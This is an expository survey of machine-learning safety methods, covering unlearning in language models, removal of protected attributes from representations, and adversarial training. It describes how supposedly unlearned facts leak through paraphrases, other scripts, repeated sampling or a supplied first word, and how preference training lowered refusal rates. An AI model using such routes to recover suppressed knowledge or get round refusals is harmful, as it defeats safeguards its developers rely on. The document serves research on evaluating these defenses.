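| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

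In the first row, much of the probability moved from "Yes" to versions in lower case or with a space in front, so tracking only the token "Yes" would make it seem that Llama had almost stopped agreeing. The problem in the other rows is more serious, because training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors a model uses to score tokens. Training on one pair moves the model in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with their meaning and can favor a token that means the opposite.

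The same thing happened when the researchers tried to train models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of the other. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts.

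Razin and colleagues prevented this by filtering the preference data. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, with a correction for length, and kept only the 5% least similar. Refusal rates then rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a term that directly raises the likelihood of preferred answers also prevented the fall, but improved refusals less. The filter needs pairs of answers, so it doesn't directly help with unlearning, where the forget set has no preferred answers.

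### Why a high average loss guarantees no errors

The direction problem also appears when the forget set's loss is the measure of success. The loss of an answer in bits is −log₂ p. If the true answer is not the model's most probable one, its probability is at most ½, so its loss is at least 1 bit. Averaging over examples gives

error rate ≤ average loss in bits

Lowering the loss is therefore a sound way to reduce errors. Unlearning, though, aims to make the model get the forget set wrong, and raising an upper bound on the error rate doesn't guarantee any errors. If one answer has a loss of 100 bits and nine others have a loss of 0.1 bits each, the average is about 10 bits, but the model still gives each of those nine correct answers with a probability of 0.93.

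Gradient ascent has no protection against this, because the loss on one answer can rise forever and outweigh the others. It also keeps pushing at nearly full strength on an answer that is already very unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon produces gibberish. They designed NPO to slow it down. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

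(2/β) × log( 1 + (p / p_ref)^β )

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the original model and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. The gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β). With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.002 when the answer has become 1,000 times rarer.

Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss cannot fall below zero, so suppressing one answer very strongly cannot make up for leaving the rest untouched. With β = 1, an untouched answer has a loss of 2 log 2, or 1.386, and a fully suppressed one has a loss of zero. Fully suppressing one answer in ten would lower the average only to 1.248. To lower it to 0.01, training would have to cut the answers to less than 1% of their original probability on average, provided that none had become more likely.

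Lowering the NPO loss is therefore a sound way to suppress the exact sentences in the forget set, but the loss doesn't measure how likely their paraphrases are. On a single example, NPO pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but by smaller and smaller amounts. So the probability of the paraphrase in the earlier example would still rise above 0.99 if NPO continued until the target's probability fell to one in a million. In practice, NPO usually stops much earlier, which limits this effect.

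NPO improved the results on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. They counted unlearning as meaningful if a statistical test of the two models' scores gave a p-value above 0.05. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO with an added term for the kept authors passed while preserving most of the model's other abilities. With tuned weights, it also passed at 50% and 90%. However, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference in scores computed from fixed answers. It doesn't show that the model has forgotten other wordings of the facts.

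### Changing the wording or the language

The wording of the question also matters, because unlearning usually trains on one phrasing of each question. Researchers often test this with an automatic paraphrase. *SAUL* (2026) used a language model to rewrite each TOFU question with a new sentence structure and no more than three consecutive words in common with the original, keeping the correct answer the same. This tests only one more phrasing of each question, leaving many others untested.

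Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran a much wider test in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, covering 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase. They taught facts in one language to models from three families, unlearned the facts in that language, and then varied the language of the question and answer. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the knowledge in the training language. They measured removal by the likelihood of the true answer, on a scale where 0% is the model before unlearning and 100% is a model retrained without the facts.

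| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Knowledge left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU (disrupts internal representations) | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

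All three methods look successful in the training language. RMU looks the best there but leaves the most knowledge in other languages, while gradient difference carries over to them best. Its 110.5% means answers became less likely than in a model that never learned the facts, so some of its success may come from general damage, as with gradient ascent on image generators.

A model that has unlearned a fact in one script can still produce it in another. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned facts with Hindi questions written in Roman letters. The likelihood of the true answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but when the same question was in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. These figures are averages per token, so at 0.955 a ten-token answer would still appear word for word about 63% of the time. A behavior is at least as likely as any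 one string that expresses it, so a high likelihood for one string is strong evidence that the behavior survives, while a low likelihood is weak evidence that it is gone.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the likelihood of the unlearned answer. After unlearning in English, the likelihood of an author's name was 0.621 when the question began with "What is" and 0.827 when a reordered version began with "Tell me". Across all three model families, paraphrases that changed modal verbs, such as "can" or "would", left the answers most accessible.

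Rewording doesn't defeat every method. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and instead alters the model's internal activity when a gate detects that a question concerns the forgotten material. In a test of forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the original and paraphrased questions gave identical results on every metric. A question whose topic the gate fails to recognize could still get the original answer.

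Unlearning with many paraphrases and languages spreads q over more of the behavior, so fewer wordings of a fact are left untouched, although the bound is still a lower bound. But Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in all languages did more damage to the facts the model should keep and to its ability to write in those languages. They instead chose a few training languages whose internal representations were closest to those of the remaining languages. This left 7.8% to 27.3% less knowledge in the untrained languages than choosing at random did.

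### Leaks over many samples

Even with the question fixed, a single answer is a poor test. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and produces the same answer each time. A deployed model usually samples its tokens at random, and people can ask again. If each sample has an independent 1% chance of revealing a fact, the chance of at least one leak in 200 samples is

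1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, replaced the single answer with an upper bound on the probability of a leak. They sample many answers, count those that reveal the fact, and compute the highest leak probability that is statistically compatible with the count. This bound points in the sound direction and covers any wording that the leak detector recognizes. If none of n samples leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is

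leak probability ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 1,024 samples contain no leaks, the bound is therefore 0.29%. The chance of at least one leak in another 200 samples could still be as high as 44%, so the test has to include as many samples as the attempts people might make.

They applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten, but for 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. The true probabilities may be below 10%, but sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

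The amount of leakage grows quickly with the number of samples. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure leakage by the average score of the most revealing answer among k samples, which they call leak@k. They drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used a separate language model to judge whether each answer implied the true one. Because this score is yes or no, leak@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k answers would reveal the true one.

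| Model | Leak in 1 sample | In 16 samples | In 128 samples | Score on kept authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| LoUK, another unlearning method | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
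| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The NPO model's score rises from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128, but the retrained model, which never saw the facts, also reaches 0.622. Some facts are easy to guess in 128 attempts, and the scoring model probably accepts some wrong answers. Distance from the retrained model is therefore a fairer measure. NPO leaves 31% of the original gap after one sample and 47% after 128, so repeated sampling reveals more of what the model remembers, though much less than one would infer from the raw score of 0.745.

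The leaks must also be very uneven across questions. If every question had the average 20.6% chance of leaking per sample under NPO, practically all would leak within 128 samples. Only 74.5% do, so at least a quarter leak rarely or never, while others leak often.

Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest why a model that leaks nothing under greedy decoding can leak a whole passage under random sampling. Unlearning may make only the first sensitive token unlikely. If sampling happens to pick that token anyway, the model assigns high probability to the next ones and completes the passage. Sampling only from the most probable tokens greatly reduced the leaks, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. A company that controls the sampling settings can therefore reduce the risk, but not once other people have the weights.

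Scholten and colleagues proposed an entropy penalty, which makes the model's answers to questions about the forget set less varied, so that its samples stay close to its most probable answer. This reduces leaks if that answer is harmless, but the penalty cannot remove a fact from that answer. In their experiments, the penalty lowered both the average overlap and its spread. But in the test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, NPO leaked slightly more with the penalty than without it.

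### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested whether common metrics can detect a model's knowledge of a fact. They trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's forget set and 30 on similar material without them. The first group learned the facts in different forms, including biographies and paraphrases, so a metric based on one exact sentence could miss that knowledge. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge higher than one without it, so random scoring would give 0.5.

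| Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Truth ratio (compares right and wrong answers) | 0.95 |
| Extraction strength (how little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest) | 0.92 |
| Exact memorization (share of answer tokens predicted correctly) | 0.90 |
| Word overlap, paraphrased | 0.89 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 |
| Probability, paraphrased | 0.71 |

The probability of the exact answer ranks the models wrongly in 18% of pairs, which is consistent with the difference between the probability of one string and the probability of a behavior. Paraphrasing raises the faithfulness of word overlap from 0.79 to 0.89 but lowers that of probability from 0.82 to 0.71. One paraphrase is still one string, and its probability also depends on how likely the model is to use that wording. The truth ratio may do better because it compares the right answer with wrong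 ones, so a model that gives the whole style of answer a low probability doesn't automatically appear not to know the fact.

These scores come from models that had ordinary training, and a metric can become less reliable when training is aimed at lowering it. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested about 400 unlearned models, compressing their weights to 4-bit precision or briefly retraining them on the forget set. Extraction strength had the best combined score. The truth ratio fell to third place because many models whose truth ratio indicated forgetting relearned the facts faster than a model that had never known them. Dorna and colleagues also cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rewording the inputs raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

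### Refusals and the model's own wordings

Training a model to say "I don't know" replaces the lower bound with an upper one. A refusal is not in S, so

P(S) ≤ 1 − P(refusal)

If the model refuses a question 95% of the time, the revealing answers, across all wordings, have a combined probability of at most 5%. Training on sample refusals raises a lower bound on the probability of refusal, which lowers the upper bound on the probability of revealing the fact. *Selective Amnesia* uses substitute images on the same principle, and in both cases the guarantee is strong only when the model fits the substitute almost perfectly.

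The comparison of methods in *OpenUnlearning* seems to contradict this. A method that trains only on refusals scored 0.08 for forgetting, where higher is better, compared with 0.52 for NPO and 0.97 for gradient difference. The retrained model scored 0.31. The low score may come partly from the metrics, most of which supply part of the true answer and test the model on the rest. Suppose refusal training lowers the probability of the first token of a 20-token answer to 0.01 and leaves the others at 0.98. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is still 0.78, although the model would start that answer only once in 100 attempts.

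The metrics still reveal a real weakness, because someone who supplies the first word of the answer could get the rest. The upper bound holds only for the exact wording of the question, and a reworded question might not trigger the refusal. Zhang and colleagues also observed that models trained on refusals tended to answer "I don't know" even to ordinary common-sense questions.

Some methods train a model toward safe answers while also lowering the likelihood of unwanted ones. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes adding safe answers to gradient ascent to partly redirect the training. Only raising the likelihood of the safe answers comes with a guarantee, but lowering the likelihood of the unwanted ones may remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in place.

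Another option is to keep training downward but update the list of wordings. The gradient of the behavior's log-probability is

gradient of log P(S) = average gradient of log p(y), over revealing answers drawn from the model itself

When the forget set is made of the model's own current leaks, q matches the model's mix of wordings and the ELBO is tight. The forget set therefore gives the right direction for a small step. That step changes the mix, so the model then has to generate new samples.

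Li and colleagues move toward this by adding the model's most confident answers to the unlearning data. RULE, proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, comes closer. In each epoch it samples answers to the forget questions, keeps those that a leak detector flags, and trains against them along with the original answers. On TOFU, its leak rate over 128 samples was 0.041, and it scored highest in the comparison on the kept authors. The gain was smaller on MUSE, a benchmark of real news articles, where the most revealing of 16 answers had an average overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO, a stronger variant.

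RULE's figure of 0.041 is far below the 0.622 of the retrained model, which never saw the data, so RULE makes the true answers much rarer than they are in that model. That helps if the goal is to suppress a fact, but it doesn't reproduce the retrained model. The TOFU result relies on the same kind of detector to choose the leaks for training and to score the final model, so a wording that the detector misses would be left out of both the training and the score. RULE also asks each question in one fixed form, so its training doesn't directly cover the changes of phrasing and script that brought facts back in the tests by Skow and colleagues.

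## Removing a protected attribute from a model's internal representation

Some methods try to remove information from a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. In a typical text classifier, an encoder turns a text into a vector of several hundred numbers, and a smaller network makes a decision from that vector. The vector is the model's internal representation of the text. A lender or an employer may want the decision not to depend on a protected attribute, such as the writer's gender or race. Leaving the attribute out of the input is not enough, because people's wording often reveals it. But if the vector contained no information about the attribute, no decision computed from it could depend on the attribute.

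Encoders pick up protected attributes without anyone intending it. DeepMoji is an encoder trained to predict which emoji suits a tweet. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a decoder on DeepMoji's vectors. A decoder here is a program that predicts the attribute from the vector. This one predicted whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, their proxy for race, and was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

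### Information and the loss of a decoder

Let z be the attribute and h the vector. Their mutual information is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about z:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z|h)

H(z) is the entropy of the attribute, which is log 2, or about 0.693, when the attribute has two equally common values. H(z|h) is the average uncertainty about z that remains once h is known. The mutual information is zero exactly when the vector contains no information about the attribute.

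The remaining uncertainty is the average of −log p(z|h), where p(z|h) is the true probability of the attribute given the vector. Nobody knows this probability for a real encoder, but a decoder q(z|h) can estimate it. The average of log p(z|h) − log q(z|h) is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Putting q in place of p therefore gives a lower bound:

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − average loss of the decoder

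The loss is −log q(z|h) for the true attribute, and the gap is the KL divergence. Barber and Agakov (2003) derived this bound in *The IM Algorithm* to send more information over noisy channels. Their algorithm raises the bound by alternately improving the encoder and the decoder. This is the sound direction to push it, because a low loss proves that the information is there.

Adversarial removal pushes the same bound down. A decoder, called the adversary, learns to predict the attribute, while the encoder learns to increase the adversary's loss. Suppose the representation h is a single number, +1 or −1, that matches a person's gender 90% of the time. The best decoder has a loss of 0.325, so the bound equals the true information, 0.368. If the encoder then reverses the sign of h, the old decoder is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss rises to 2.083 and the bound falls to −1.390, but the information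 is still 0.368, and a new decoder would quickly learn to predict gender from h.

### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a new decoder, which they call the attacker, could recover an attribute after adversarial training. The attacker had the same design and training data as the adversary, but its training began only after the encoder's had finished. The data were 166,000 tweets labeled by dialect and another 160,000 from 436 Twitter users of known gender and age group. Each attribute had two equally common values. The encoder's main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user.

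The table shows how far each decoder's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Adversary during training | Attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 14.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Mention | Race | 21.5 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 10.1 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Mention | Age | 9.4 | 0.4 | 7.3 |

In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0%. The test used 10,000 tweets, so a decoder with no information would usually score within 1 point of 50%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

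Lowering the bound did remove some information. It cut the attacker's advantage on race in the sentiment task by more than half, but barely reduced its advantage on gender. The adversary's score did not reflect this difference. The score was closer to chance on gender than on race, although the attacker recovered gender more often than it recovered race in the sentiment task.

The leak was concentrated in certain tweets, so an accuracy of 56% is less harmless than it may sound. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained ten attackers. At least nine attackers agreed on each of 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them (82%).

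Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Tripling the adversary's weight raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%. Restarting the adversary at intervals or giving it a head start did not help. Neither method trains the adversary to its best performance before every encoder update, so neither tests whether it would help to tighten the bound before each step that lowers it.

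Adversarial training has a similar problem in large language models. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) applied it to a model that summarizes health records, to hide the patient's gender in the vector for the last token. A later decoder's accuracy at predicting gender from that vector fell only from 76.9% to 70.0%, where chance was 50%. The average of the vectors for all tokens still revealed gender more than 99% of the time, so training against one vector had little effect on the other.

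### An upper bound that needs a good decoder

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, point out that lower bounds are unsuitable for minimizing information and propose an upper bound instead:

CLUB = average of log p(z|h) over real pairs − average of log p(z|h) over shuffled pairs

A real pair joins a person's vector h to that person's attribute z, while a shuffled pair takes h from one person and z from another, picked independently. CLUB is the average of log p(z|h) over real pairs minus its average over shuffled pairs. Mutual information has the same first term but subtracts the average of log p(z). By Jensen's inequality, averaging log p(z|h) over unrelated vectors gives at most log p(z), so CLUB subtracts the same amount or less and is never below the mutual information. The two are equal only when the vector and the attribute are independent. In the example with one number, CLUB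 is 0.879 and the mutual information is 0.368.

The formula requires the true p(z|h), which is exactly what nobody knows. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that the classic upper bound also needs a known conditional probability, whereas most lower bounds do not. Cheng and colleagues therefore substitute a trained decoder q, and they acknowledge that the result may no longer be an upper bound. They prove that it remains one if

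KL( p(z, h) ‖ q(z|h) p(h) ) ≤ KL( p(z) p(h) ‖ q(z|h) p(h) )

The condition requires the decoder's predictions to fit the real pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones. The right side minus the left equals the amount by which the learned CLUB exceeds the mutual information. After the encoder reverses the sign of h, the old decoder violates the condition, and the learned CLUB drops to −0.879 while the mutual information stays at 0.368. A decoder that always predicts 50% gives a learned CLUB of zero, no matter how much information the vector contains about the attribute.

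Training the decoder on real pairs helps satisfy the condition. Cheng and colleagues also show that if the decoder's average KL divergence from the true p(z|h) is at most ε, the learned CLUB is either a valid upper bound or wrong by less than ε. But measuring ε would require knowing p(z|h). An encoder that can make the decoder predict poorly without removing information can therefore push down the learned upper bound, as it can with the lower bound.

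### Erasing everything a linear decoder can find

A more modest goal is to stop linear decoders from recovering the attribute. A linear decoder makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that every group has the same mean vector if and only if no linear decoder can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual logarithmic one.

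One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear decoder's average output for each group is its output at that group's mean vector, so its average loss is at least what it would be if everyone had their group's mean vector. If women and men have the same mean vector, the decoder would then give everyone the same output, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For an attribute with two values, it replaces each vector h with

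h − c × [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ] / [ cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c ]

Here μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and c is the covariance of the vectors with the attribute. The vector c points along the difference between the group means. The fraction measures how far h lies in the attribute's direction, adjusting for correlations among the vector's entries.

Belrose and colleagues note that LEACE also minimizes a lower bound on mutual information. But it is the best bound any linear decoder can give, and LEACE brings it to zero using a formula rather than training networks against each other. No linear decoder trained later on the same data can do better than a constant guess.

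"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests its method on short biographies labeled by gender and profession, using vectors from BERT, an early language model. After LEACE was applied, linear decoders could predict gender only at chance level, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What equal means leave open

A nonlinear decoder may still fully recover the protected attribute after LEACE. Suppose a vector has two numbers, each +1 or −1, which match for women and differ for men, with all four combinations equally common. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the two numbers is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they could also recover gender this way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear decoder fully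 trained on the data used to fit LEACE must score at chance on those data, so its failure is no evidence that a nonlinear decoder would fail too.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. The group means of new data will differ slightly, and they may differ a lot if the new data come from a different population.

Even a linear decoder can find the attribute within a subgroup. Suppose two professions are equally common, and women make up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. One number in the vector averages 1 in the first profession and 0 in the second, for women and men alike, so its overall mean is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To make these means equal, an eraser could remove the difference between the professions, but then the number would be useless for predicting profession. It could instead add 0.6 to every man's number, but that would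 reveal gender within each profession. He et al. prove that this conflict arises whenever the attribute and the task are associated. They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs and found that leaks within groups persisted after LEACE in all four image models.

The BERT results point to the same problem. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap in how well a classifier recognized the professions of women and men with the same job. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Although that classifier was linear, this did not violate LEACE's guarantee, because the guarantee covers women and men overall but not within each profession.

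TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalizes the means within each task group instead. It doesn't hide what can be inferred about the protected attribute from the task label. In the example, anyone who knew only a person's profession could still guess their gender correctly 80% of the time.

### Tests against nonlinear decoders

Newer methods try to match whole distributions instead of only their means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes LEOPARD, which first applies a version of LEACE and then searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which the vectors for women and men have the same distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT vectors of biographies, with small neural networks as the decoders. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods.

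| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

All four versions bring gender accuracy close to chance, but they reduce profession accuracy far more than LEACE does. The gender figures are only lower bounds on what the best decoder could achieve. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several nonlinear decoders and reported the most accurate. The best of the earlier methods, which included FaRM and KRaM, left gender accuracy 8 points above chance on BERT vectors of the biographies, and 14 points above chance when they used a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task. Each team used its own setup, so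 the choice of decoders may not explain the whole difference.

The paper's own method, Obliviator, minimizes a measure of dependence that is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. In effect, it searches over a very broad family of smooth functions instead of training one adversary. After erasure, all the decoders tested predicted gender at about chance level. On vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, Obliviator achieved this with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, provided that it could use the profession labels during erasure. However, the measure must be estimated from a finite sample, so a value near zero does not prove independence.

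Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a second network that must rebuild the original vector from the erased vector and the attribute. They prove that erasure removes the attribute and nothing else if the second network rebuilds the vector perfectly, the erased vector is independent of the attribute, and everything else in the original vector is also independent of the attribute. Training may not achieve the first two conditions, and the third is unlikely to hold for gender and profession. On BERT, gender accuracy was about 56% and profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 61% for the better version of Obliviator at a similar level of erasure. On Llama-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was about 81%, but the decoder still identified gender about 63% of the time.

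## Training against the failures that a search has found

A search for bad behavior can miss it, just as a decoder can fail to find an attribute that is present. Developers look for inputs that make a model fail, train the model to handle them, and search again. The worst failure a search finds is only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail, so training until the search finds nothing may leave a worse failure on inputs the search doesn't try.

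### Adversarial training and its inner search

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. A change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on the most damaging changes:

minimize over θ: average over images of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, and δ for a change to the image that alters each pixel value by at most ε. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

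Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack, an algorithm that searches for a damaging δ. Whatever change δ_A the attack finds,

loss(x + δ_A) ≤ max over δ of loss(x + δ)

Training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss. Running a strong attack before every update keeps the bound nearly tight, like refitting q before every small step down. A weak attack leaves a gap between the bound and the worst loss, which training can widen.

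The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation of the common attacks. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that should raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moves back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it, and often repeats the search from several random starting points.

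Suppose that an image has a single pixel value, which may change by up to 8 levels, and that training changes the losses as follows.

| Change to the pixel value | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| +4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| +8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Loss that FGSM finds | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Largest loss | 2.0 | 2.0 |

FGSM only tries −8 or +8, so it misses the new peak at +4. The loss it finds falls by 95%, but the largest loss stays the same.

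### The collapse of one-step training

Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. They then tested the classifiers with a strong version of PGD that took 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes of training |
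|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The models at 0.00% would look fine to anyone who tested them only on ordinary images. They had been fairly robust until late in training. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked accuracy under both attacks during a run. Around epoch 13, it suddenly fell under PGD and rose under FGSM. The training loss kept improving while the model became defenseless against a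 better search.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which the model changes so that its gradient, which FGSM relies on entirely, no longer points toward damaging inputs. When Wong and colleagues attacked collapsed models with PGD, the damaging changes to the input tended to lie between zero and the limit, as in the one-pixel example.

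Starting FGSM from a random point within the permitted range was enough to prevent the collapse without a much stronger attack, and a slightly larger step improved the result. But the collapse returned with a step of 16/255, which always ends at the limit of the range. Wong and colleagues conclude that the training examples need to cover the whole range. With this repair, one-step training came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time.

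Even 46.06% is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible change, because a better attack might find more failures. The exact value can be computed for small networks. Wong and colleagues did this for a digit classifier trained with the repaired FGSM, with changes limited to a tenth of the brightness range. Its accuracy was 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% under the worst possible change, so PGD missed failures on only about 0.7% of the images.

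Catastrophic overfitting is still a practical concern. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, uses plain FGSM training as a baseline to show how well other methods avoid the collapse.

### Defenses that only defeated weak attacks

Two years before the repair of FGSM training, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had described the gap between what an attack finds and what exists. They call it obscurity:

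obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with a particular attack

The true adversarial risk is the worst loss that a permitted change to an image can cause, averaged over all images. A defense can lower its measured risk by removing damaging inputs or by making them harder for the attack to find. The second method only hides the damaging inputs and doesn't lower the true risk.

To see which had happened, Uesato and colleagues attacked published defenses with a method that needs no gradients. It makes small random changes to the input and measures how the output changes, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

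| Defense | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR10 | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training with PGD, CIFAR10 | 47% | below 47% |
| Non-differentiable processing, ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Randomization, ImageNet | 36% | below 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

The score of one of the best-scoring defenses fell to zero. Adversarial training with PGD had a lower original score, but that score held up, as one would expect if its search had kept the bound fairly tight during training. Failures like the first were common in the field. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating defenses.

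### Minimizing an upper bound on the worst loss

Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss under any permitted change, without searching for failures, and trains the network to lower that bound. This is sound because the worst-case loss can't exceed the bound.

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take, then computes the lowest and highest value of every unit in the next layer, and so on to the output. For example, suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1. One unit computes the larger of x and 0, another computes the larger of −x and 0, and the output is their sum. The output is then the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. IBP adds the two units' upper bounds of 1 and gets an upper bound of 2 for the output, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two units cannot both be positive.

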